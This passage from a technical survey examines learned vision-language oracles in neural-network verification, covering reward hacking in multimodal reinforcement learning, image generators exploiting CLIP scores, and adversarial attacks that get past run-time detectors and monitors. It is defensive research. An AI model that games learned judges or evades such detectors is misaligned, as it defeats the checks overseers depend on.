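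Some of the new instructions described the scene wrongly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched the model's misperception. An oracle's captions could become inaccurate too if developers kept rewording them to get better verdicts, and readers could then no longer tell from a caption what the property means.

The more harmful kind of error also differs between a reward and the stop-sign property. A judge that approves unfinished work gives the robot something to exploit, while one that overlooks a success only slows learning. In the stop-sign property, a falsely detected sign causes a false alarm, while a missed sign hides a violation. An instruction that removed every false detection but missed 31% of real cases would therefore make a better reward but a worse oracle for this property. The more harmful error is the same for both when the concept appears in the property's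 conclusion, as in "if the robot reports that it has finished, the nut is on the peg".

The search for better wordings could also end on an instruction that causes the model to never approve anything. Developers would soon notice this if the model supplied a reward, because the robot would learn nothing, but if the model served as an oracle, the stop-sign property would hold vacuously and the verifier would report success.

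### What made multimodal reward hacking better or worse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. In the main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They sorted the failures into three categories:

- **Decision hacking**: the model refuses harmless questions because refusals earn more.
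- **Evidence hacking**: the model mentions objects to collect a bonus for visual evidence, whether or not the picture supports them.
- **Reward-form hacking**: the model gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

A much larger vision-language model judged the results. The reward hacking rate is the share of answers that it classified as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among the answers that earned more reward than the model's answers before reinforcement learning. If this second rate is higher, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. The other two measures are the average change in quality after reinforcement learning, on a ten-point scale, and the share of answers that got worse.

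Under several rewards and model sizes, the failure rate was higher among newly rewarded answers than overall. Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, since an answer can earn more reward than before and still repeat an old failure. A team that retrains a driving network could make a similar comparison by checking whether people find missed signs more often in pictures where the network newly satisfies the oracle property than overall.

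The table gives the reward hacking rate for three rewards and four model sizes, in billions of parameters:

| What the reward checked | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from the correct answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and checking the answer reduced hacking at every size. Checking for visual evidence slightly increased it, because a model could pass the check just by naming objects. Ambiguous questions raised hacking rates further, by 9 percentage points for the smallest model under the evidence reward. The training algorithm also mattered. In a stress test that rewarded only one exact refusal phrase, the rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO.

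On a separate task about charts, a vision-language model rather than a keyword list checked the evidence, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues infer that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but they used the two checks on different tasks. The same model also checked the evidence during training and judged the results, so it could have missed the same errors both times. Most of the other rewards were fixed rules, so the study is better evidence about incomplete checks than about the errors of learned judges.

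### Image generators trained on CLIP-type scores

Image generators control every pixel, so they have much more freedom than a robot. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit pictures to raise a chosen score. They warn that a score for how well picture and text match can rise without the requested change appearing, so they add a second signal, which compares an image generator's predictions for a description of the wanted picture with its predictions for a description of the original. This kind of editing aims at a useful picture rather than a fooling image, so a misleading score can arise without anyone looking for one.

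*DiT-Air* (2025) describes a generator trained with HPSv2 as its reward model. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP that learned from people's preferences between pictures, and it occasionally gave very high scores to poor ones. Stopping the training early limited the problem, and the finished generator made pictures that had fewer flaws and matched their descriptions better. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the paper has no curve showing where the peak lies. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also describes scores that rise while people judge the pictures worse.

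The problem extends beyond CLIP. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Grounding DINO as one of its rewards, the same detector that Elboher and colleagues use to locate a bird's beak. According to Yao and colleagues, the paper shows that rewards for beauty and rewards for matching the text can each be exploited. In *GARDO* (2025), a generator trained on a text-recognition score produced readable text, but picture quality fell.

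### How a proof differs from a reward

Training on a reward raises an average, so it can make some results worse while improving others. In the best combination that Yao and colleagues tested, average quality rose, but 26.4% of the answers got worse. A proof has to cover every picture that the oracle accepts. A single failure among them refutes the property, and improvements on other pictures can't offset it. This makes exploitation less likely on the accepted pictures.

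Verifying every input can also make exploitation more likely. If the oracle falsely detects a sign in one very rare picture, that picture hardly affects the average reward, so training on the reward would mostly ignore it. A verifier can report the picture as a counterexample, and the network must then brake in response to it to pass verification. A large region may contain many such pictures, including attacked ones. The surest way to satisfy the oracle on all of them is to compute something close to what the oracle computes, and a network that does so is likely to miss the same signs the oracle misses.

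A proof can also mislead without any reward hacking in the usual sense. *GARDO* defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy that maximizes the proxy reward has a lower true reward than the initial policy. A driving network that used to ignore 50 signs and now ignores one has improved, so it doesn't meet this definition. But the intended property covers every picture, so one ignored sign makes it false.

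A proof either passes or fails, which makes exploitation less likely. A network gains nothing by satisfying the oracle more strongly than the property requires, whereas the gibberish texts kept gaining reward long after they had overtaken GPT-5's answers. The divergence D quantifies this difference. If 3% of candidate networks pass, keeping one of them at random gives D = log(1/0.03), or about 3.5, however many candidates there are. Choosing the best of 90 by score gives about the same D, but choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and D keeps growing with the number of candidates.

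A pass mark gives limited protection because it doesn't remove the errors above it. The robot arm, for example, exploited a reward that could only be 0 or 1. Developers also lose this protection if they train on a graded penalty or pick the network that satisfies the property by the widest margin.

Ordinary reward training has no equivalent of the verifier's search for failures. This search makes exploitation less likely, since a network can't pass by failing only on rare pictures that the oracle judges correctly. Adv-RM comes closest, but it uses a second reward model to detect the first one's errors. The verifier relies only on the oracle's judgments, so its search never exposes a sign that the oracle misses, and retraining on its counterexamples can even make exploitation more likely.

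Finally, a classifier does not control its inputs, and for the stop-sign car this probably reduces the risk more than anything else. The reward model that gave gibberish such high scores never gave them to random tokens, and a camera on a road likewise delivers pictures that nobody has optimised against the oracle. Training can teach the car to ignore signs that the oracle misses, but it can't make those signs more common. Somebody could make them more common by putting stickers on signs, and the proof gives no protection if a sticker makes the oracle miss a sign. The rover that steers towards a traffic cone influences what its camera sees, and an image generator determines the whole picture, so the experiments with robots and generators apply to them almost directly.

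## Making a learned oracle harder to exploit

Developers can protect an oracle by retraining its encoder, certifying its verdicts, adding more oracles, screening its pictures or having people check its outputs. Researchers have measured most of these defences on classifiers and reward models, so their effect on a proof has to be inferred. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is very useful for a classifier, which processes only the pictures it is sent. But an oracle property covers every possible picture, whether or not anyone makes it, including the one that would get past the defence.

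### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on pictures altered to mislead it. Schlarmann and colleagues do this with a method called FARE. They start with a copy φ of CLIP's original image encoder φ₀ and adjust φ to minimise the average over training pictures x of

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

For each picture, an attack searches for the altered version whose new embedding is farthest from the picture's original embedding. Training then moves the new embedding back toward the original one. The method needs no labels or captions, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

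Developers can keep using their captions because the embeddings of unaltered pictures barely change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a picture's cosine with any caption changes by at most twice the distance its embedding moves, divided by the embedding's original length, ‖φ₀(x)‖. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.1, for example, no concept score changes by more than 0.02. The verdict on the stop sign in plain view would then stay the same, since the picture scored 0.29 for the stop sign and 0.24 for the speed limit sign. The verdict on the half-hidden sign might change, because its scores were only 0.02 apart.

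An older method, TeCoA, trains on ImageNet's labels instead. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets, with the ε used in training in brackets. The last column is an F1 score for whether LLaVA, using each encoder, correctly reports if an object is in a picture:

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Object presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
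| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 75.9 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 80.8 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 72.2 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 76.3 |

The gain under attack is large, but fine-tuning made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object is present, which is what an oracle has to do. The loss of accuracy also varies widely between subjects. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. A team would have to measure the loss for its own concepts.

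An encoder can be robust but useless. On a set of tissue images with two classes of about equal size, FARE at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. An encoder that put nearly every image in the same class would produce these scores. Its answers would withstand attack because they hardly depend on the image. An oracle that became robust in this way could make a property hold vacuously, so developers should repeat the vacuity check after fine-tuning.

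Recent results for a smaller CLIP model are much weaker. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 12 datasets. FARE lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 54.4%, and its accuracy under attack was 22.8% at 1/255 but only 0.9% at 4/255. All figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could find errors that these attacks missed.

Even perfect fine-tuning would leave CLIP's ordinary mistakes in place. FARE trains the new encoder to match CLIP's original embedding, so if CLIP misses a stop sign because it stands in a car park, the new encoder learns to miss it in every slightly altered version of that picture too. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes encoders far less sensitive to small variations in pixels. This is intended, but it could plausibly make a distant sign harder to recognise.

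Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE's objective to the text encoder, changing characters instead of pixels. For each caption, training tries a blank in 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there. With one character changed in each text, this training raised accuracy at sorting news by topic from 44.5% to 63.3%. They barred changes that create new English words because allowing such changes lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%.

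A robust text encoder makes the property being proved depend less on how a caption is spelt. It does not correct the image encoder's errors.

### Whether robust encoders make exploitation harmless

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) reported that, after adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder, altering pixels to raise its score for a caption produced pictures of what the caption described. If this always happened, an image generator could score highly with a stop-sign oracle only by drawing stop signs, and optimising against the oracle would do no harm.

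But Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models by building each picture as a sum of layers, from very coarse to full resolution. They optimised all the layers together, which favours large shapes over fine patterns. A search that sets each pixel separately can produce fooling images from the same kind of encoder. A recognisable result may therefore be due to the search method, and it does not rule out an unrecognisable picture with an equally high score. Training a generator on the score would not restrict it to the kind of picture that the layered search favours.

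A recognisable picture can still be wrong for the purpose, as when the rover stops at a poster of a traffic cone. The argument also covers only pictures with high scores. The stop-sign property misses violations on real signs with low scores, and the quality of the highest-scoring pictures is no evidence about those signs.

### Certifying a verdict with random noise

A certificate proves that every change below a certain size leaves the verdict the same, whereas tests with attacks show only that those attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a way to obtain a certificate for any classifier, however large. The method builds a smoothed oracle from the original one. The smoothed oracle adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of a picture and returns the original oracle's most common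 verdict on them.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common verdict on a noisy copy and p_B the probability of the next. The smoothed verdict is then the same for every altered picture within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

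This radius is small compared with the changes made in the attacks on CLIP. A 224×224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 gives a total change of about 3.04, nearly ten times the radius. If an attacker can change every value, the certificate covers changes of only about 0.2/255 each. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

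The probabilities are estimates, so the certificate and any proof that relies on it have a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.62.

A certificate could simplify a proof. Suppose the input region is a neighbourhood of one photograph, small enough to lie within the certified radius, and the smoothed oracle outputs "yes" for the photograph. The oracle must then output "yes" throughout the region, so the verifier can leave it out of the constraints and only has to show that the car brakes for every input in the region.

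If the oracle outputs "no", however, the property holds throughout the region for any driving network. If the photograph does show a stop sign, the certificate guarantees that the oracle also misses the sign in every altered version. An oracle that relies on crossroads may give very stable verdicts that are wrong.

A certificate also adds little when a person has already labelled the photograph. Changes this small do not remove a stop sign, so the label applies to the whole neighbourhood and the team can verify braking without an oracle. Certificates are more useful for the many unlabelled photographs. If tests bound the smoothed oracle's error rate on photographs of the same kind, the certificates extend that bound to the photographs' neighbourhoods.

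### Using several oracles

It seems natural to use two oracles and rely on a verdict only when they agree. For the stop-sign property this makes matters worse. If the car has to brake only when both oracles report a sign, a miss by either one removes the requirement. If both have the error rates of the oracle in the invented set of 10,000 pictures, and their errors are independent, the expected numbers are:

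| The car must brake when | Signs missed | Signs invented |
|---|---|---|
| One particular oracle reports a sign | 20 | 90 |
| Both oracles report a sign | 39.6 | 0.9 |
| At least one oracle reports a sign | 0.4 | 179.1 |

The last rule is the safe one, and a team can apply it without putting both oracles into the same set of constraints. "If A or B, then C" is logically the same as "if A, then C" together with "if B, then C", so the team can prove the property once with each oracle. In Con_spec's truck property, where the concepts are in the conclusion, separate proofs do require both oracles to score wheels above ears. In both cases, a violation is missed only if every oracle misses it. The drawback is more false alarms, and a single one from any oracle blocks the proof.

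This calculation optimistically assumes that the two oracles err independently. If the second oracle missed 11% of the signs that the first one missed, as CLIP did with ResNet18's errors, about 2.2 signs would escape both instead of 0.4, which is still far fewer than the 20 that escape the first oracle alone.

Research on reward models provides more evidence about errors that judges share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained several reward models and optimised a language model against cautious combinations of their scores, such as the lowest score. This nearly eliminated the decline in quality when optimisation meant picking the highest-scoring of many answers, and reduced it under reinforcement learning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate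 it, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Two oracles fine-tuned from the same CLIP model are therefore a poor choice against ordinary errors, but they can still help against attacks. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA a FARE encoder, photographs altered to mislead OpenFlamingo no longer misled it, and its caption score on them was 115.9, close to LLaVA's normal score. But those attacks targeted only the original encoder. An attacker who knows about both oracles can search for a picture that misleads both, and Huang and colleagues found patterns that mislead many CLIP-like encoders at once.

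A large input region may contain such a picture even if no attacker looks for it. Adding oracles reduces how many ordinary signs a network can ignore and still pass, but does not by itself establish the intended property.

### Detecting attacks as pictures arrive

Another group of defences doesn't change CLIP's training and instead corrects pictures at test time. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) explains that many of these defences exploit a difference in how clean and attacked pictures respond to random noise. When weak noise moves a picture's embedding suspiciously little, Xing and colleagues apply a counterattack that changes pixels by up to 4/255 to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position. The counterattack requires no label because it aims only to move the embedding away from where the attacker put it.

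On 16 datasets, the counterattack raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. On clean ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell by ten percentage points. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a related method, raised accuracy under attack by 52 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one point.

Malik and colleagues adjust the correction to each picture by comparing the effects of weak and strong noise, and apply a larger correction where the difference is greater. Their method's accuracy was 65.4% on clean pictures and 58.5% under attack at 1/255. At 16/255 its accuracy was 59.8%, while every other defence they tested fell below 14%.

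*ATAC* (2025) suggests a reason for the odd result that an attack 16 times as large does no more damage. Its method compares a picture with several altered copies, and if their embeddings all shift in a similar direction, it uses that direction to undo the attack. On a dataset where CLIP has to name the country where a photograph was taken, the defended model classified attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones (66% against 16%).

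This is because the attacker starts from the correct label and pushes the picture directly away from it, so the direction of the push reveals the label. When attacks instead aimed for a chosen wrong label, *ATAC*'s average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81% to 35%. Some of the high scores for these defences may therefore come from information that the attack supplies, which is absent when CLIP misjudges a photograph that hasn't been attacked.

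Most of these tests also assume that attackers know CLIP's weights but not the defence. Three defences have results for attackers who know both:

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack (Xing and colleagues) | Six datasets, 4/255 | 16% | 1% |
| *ATAC* | Six datasets, 4/255 | 80% | 8% |
| Planted probe | ImageNet | 39.6% | 27.2% |

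The figures for *ATAC* are means of its six results and differ slightly from the averages the paper reports. The probe comes from *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A backdoor is normally a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model to force a chosen output. *Backdoor as Probe* plants one for the defender, editing the weights of one layer so that the shifts typical of attacks produce a strong response that clean images rarely cause. The defence then applies a correction to images that produce this response. Across 16 datasets, it raised accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 52.3%, and it kept about two thirds of its ImageNet accuracy when the attacker knew about it.

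For an oracle, the relevant figures are those for aware attackers, because a verifier searches the region with full access to every network in the property. It will find pictures that get past a detector if they exist and the search finishes. Several of these methods also add random noise or optimise each picture separately, so their verdicts don't come from a fixed network that a verifier can easily turn into constraints.

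CLIP can also detect attacks on another classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* scores each picture against ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and compares the scores with those of 200 clean pictures. The probability that an attacked picture got a higher score than a clean one was above 90% for most attacks and classifiers, but between 63% and 86% for two attacks whose changes follow the edges in a picture. Guessing would give 50%. The wording of the captions also mattered, since "An image with noise" worked but "A noisy image" was useless.

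Those attacks targeted only the classifier, not CLIP. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to lower the ten scores at the same time, and CLIP's record under attack suggests this would often succeed.

Hu and colleagues built a monitor from Con_spec's comparisons. Their 18 concepts give 324 ordered pairs, and for each new picture the monitor records which comparisons hold, using the affine map from ResNet18 into CLIP's space. It then checks whether this pattern is more like those of correctly classified pictures or those of misclassified ones. The monitor was about 80% accurate for both ordinary mistakes and attacks.

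Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false warnings when faults are rare. If the monitor caught 80% of ResNet18's 163 errors on the 5,000 test photographs and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, it would flag about 1,098 photographs, of which 130, or 12%, would be errors. The detector of Malik and colleagues is better, passing 95.4% of clean photographs and catching 93.2% of weak attacks. But if one photograph in 1,000 were attacked, only 2% of its warnings would be correct. A car could slow down at each warning, which would do little harm if warnings were rare but would be intolerable if they came in one frame out of 20.

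A run-time monitor can also support a verified system by handing control to a person when a picture looks unlike those on which developers tested the oracle. But if developers write the monitor into the property, it becomes another oracle. The car then has to brake only when the monitor accepts the picture and the oracle reports a sign, so each time the monitor wrongly rejects a picture of a real sign, it can hide a violation.

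### Checks by people and by measurement

In Elboher and colleagues' grounding method, the user approves each box and so can catch a wrong one, whether it came from an attack, a spurious cue or a misread sentence. But this depends on people still paying attention after seeing hundreds of correct boxes. Developers could measure that by mixing in boxes they know to be wrong. If a reviewer rejects all of 100 such boxes, their miss rate on boxes of that kind is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

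When an oracle judges too many pictures for people to approve one by one, people have to check a sample. Random samples can bound the oracle's miss rate, but they find individual misses slowly, as the roughly 1,240 checks in the invented set showed.

Ranking the pictures first could save much of this work. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses CLIP to list the concepts in each picture and calculates how often a network fails on training pictures that contain each concept. It combines these failure rates with the network's uncertainty and other signals to choose which pictures people should label. This method improved the rate at which labelling exposed distinct faults by 18.3% on average.

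If a ranking applied to an oracle made missed signs ten times as common among the top pictures, it would reduce the 1,240 checks to about 130. The ranking would have to learn from the oracle's mistakes, and if the oracle is CLIP, the concepts CLIP extracts may be least reliable on the pictures it gets wrong. The top pictures also can't be used to bound the miss rate, because they are not a random sample. A team would still need to label randomly chosen pictures, in addition to those used to find faults, to measure how many faults remain.

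A team can check whether training has exploited the oracle by keeping a second oracle out of both training and selection. Suppose a network passes with the first oracle by ignoring the 20 signs that this oracle misses. If the held-out oracle misses 11% of those signs, it exposes about 18 of them. Comparing the number of ignored signs it exposes before and after training against the first oracle would show whether the network has learned to ignore more signs or just failed to learn some.

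Counting disagreements on sampled pictures works better for this purpose than another proof. A verifier that searches a large region will probably find something that the held-out oracle misclassifies as a stop sign, and so report a violation even for a perfect car. With sampled pictures, people can look through the disagreements and decide which network is wrong. Once developers retrain the car on the violations that the held-out oracle exposes, that oracle has become part of training, and they need a new one for the next audit.

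Developers can publish the results of these checks with the proof. For the stop-sign car, they might report that the network brakes on every picture in the region that a named version of the oracle accepts. They might also report that the oracle recognised all of 3,000 randomly chosen signs from the car's routes, and give the resulting bound on its miss rate. They should add how often the oracle failed under the strongest attack tried, how many attempts came before the successful proof, and the result of the vacuity check, with a witness picture that people can inspect.

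The defences cover different errors:

| Defence | Pixel attacks | Fooling images | Spurious cues | Errors shared with the tested network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Fewer errors for small changes, with lower clean accuracy | May make high-scoring pictures more recognisable | FARE tends to preserve them | Little effect expected |
| Smoothing certificate | No change of verdict within a small radius | No protection, since a wrong verdict can be stable | No protection | No protection |
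| Separate proofs with several oracles | Helps unless one picture misleads them all | Helps unless one picture misleads them all | Helps if the oracles rely on different cues | Helps as far as the oracles' errors differ |
| Run-time detection | Strong against unaware attackers, often weak against aware ones | Little evidence | Catches some ordinary mistakes | Weaker if the monitor uses the tested network's embeddings |
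| Human approval of each verdict | Exposes a wrong verdict on the picture shown | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Random labelled sample | Almost never contains an attacked picture | Almost never contains one | Measures their effect in the sampled conditions | Bounds the oracle's misses, shared or not |
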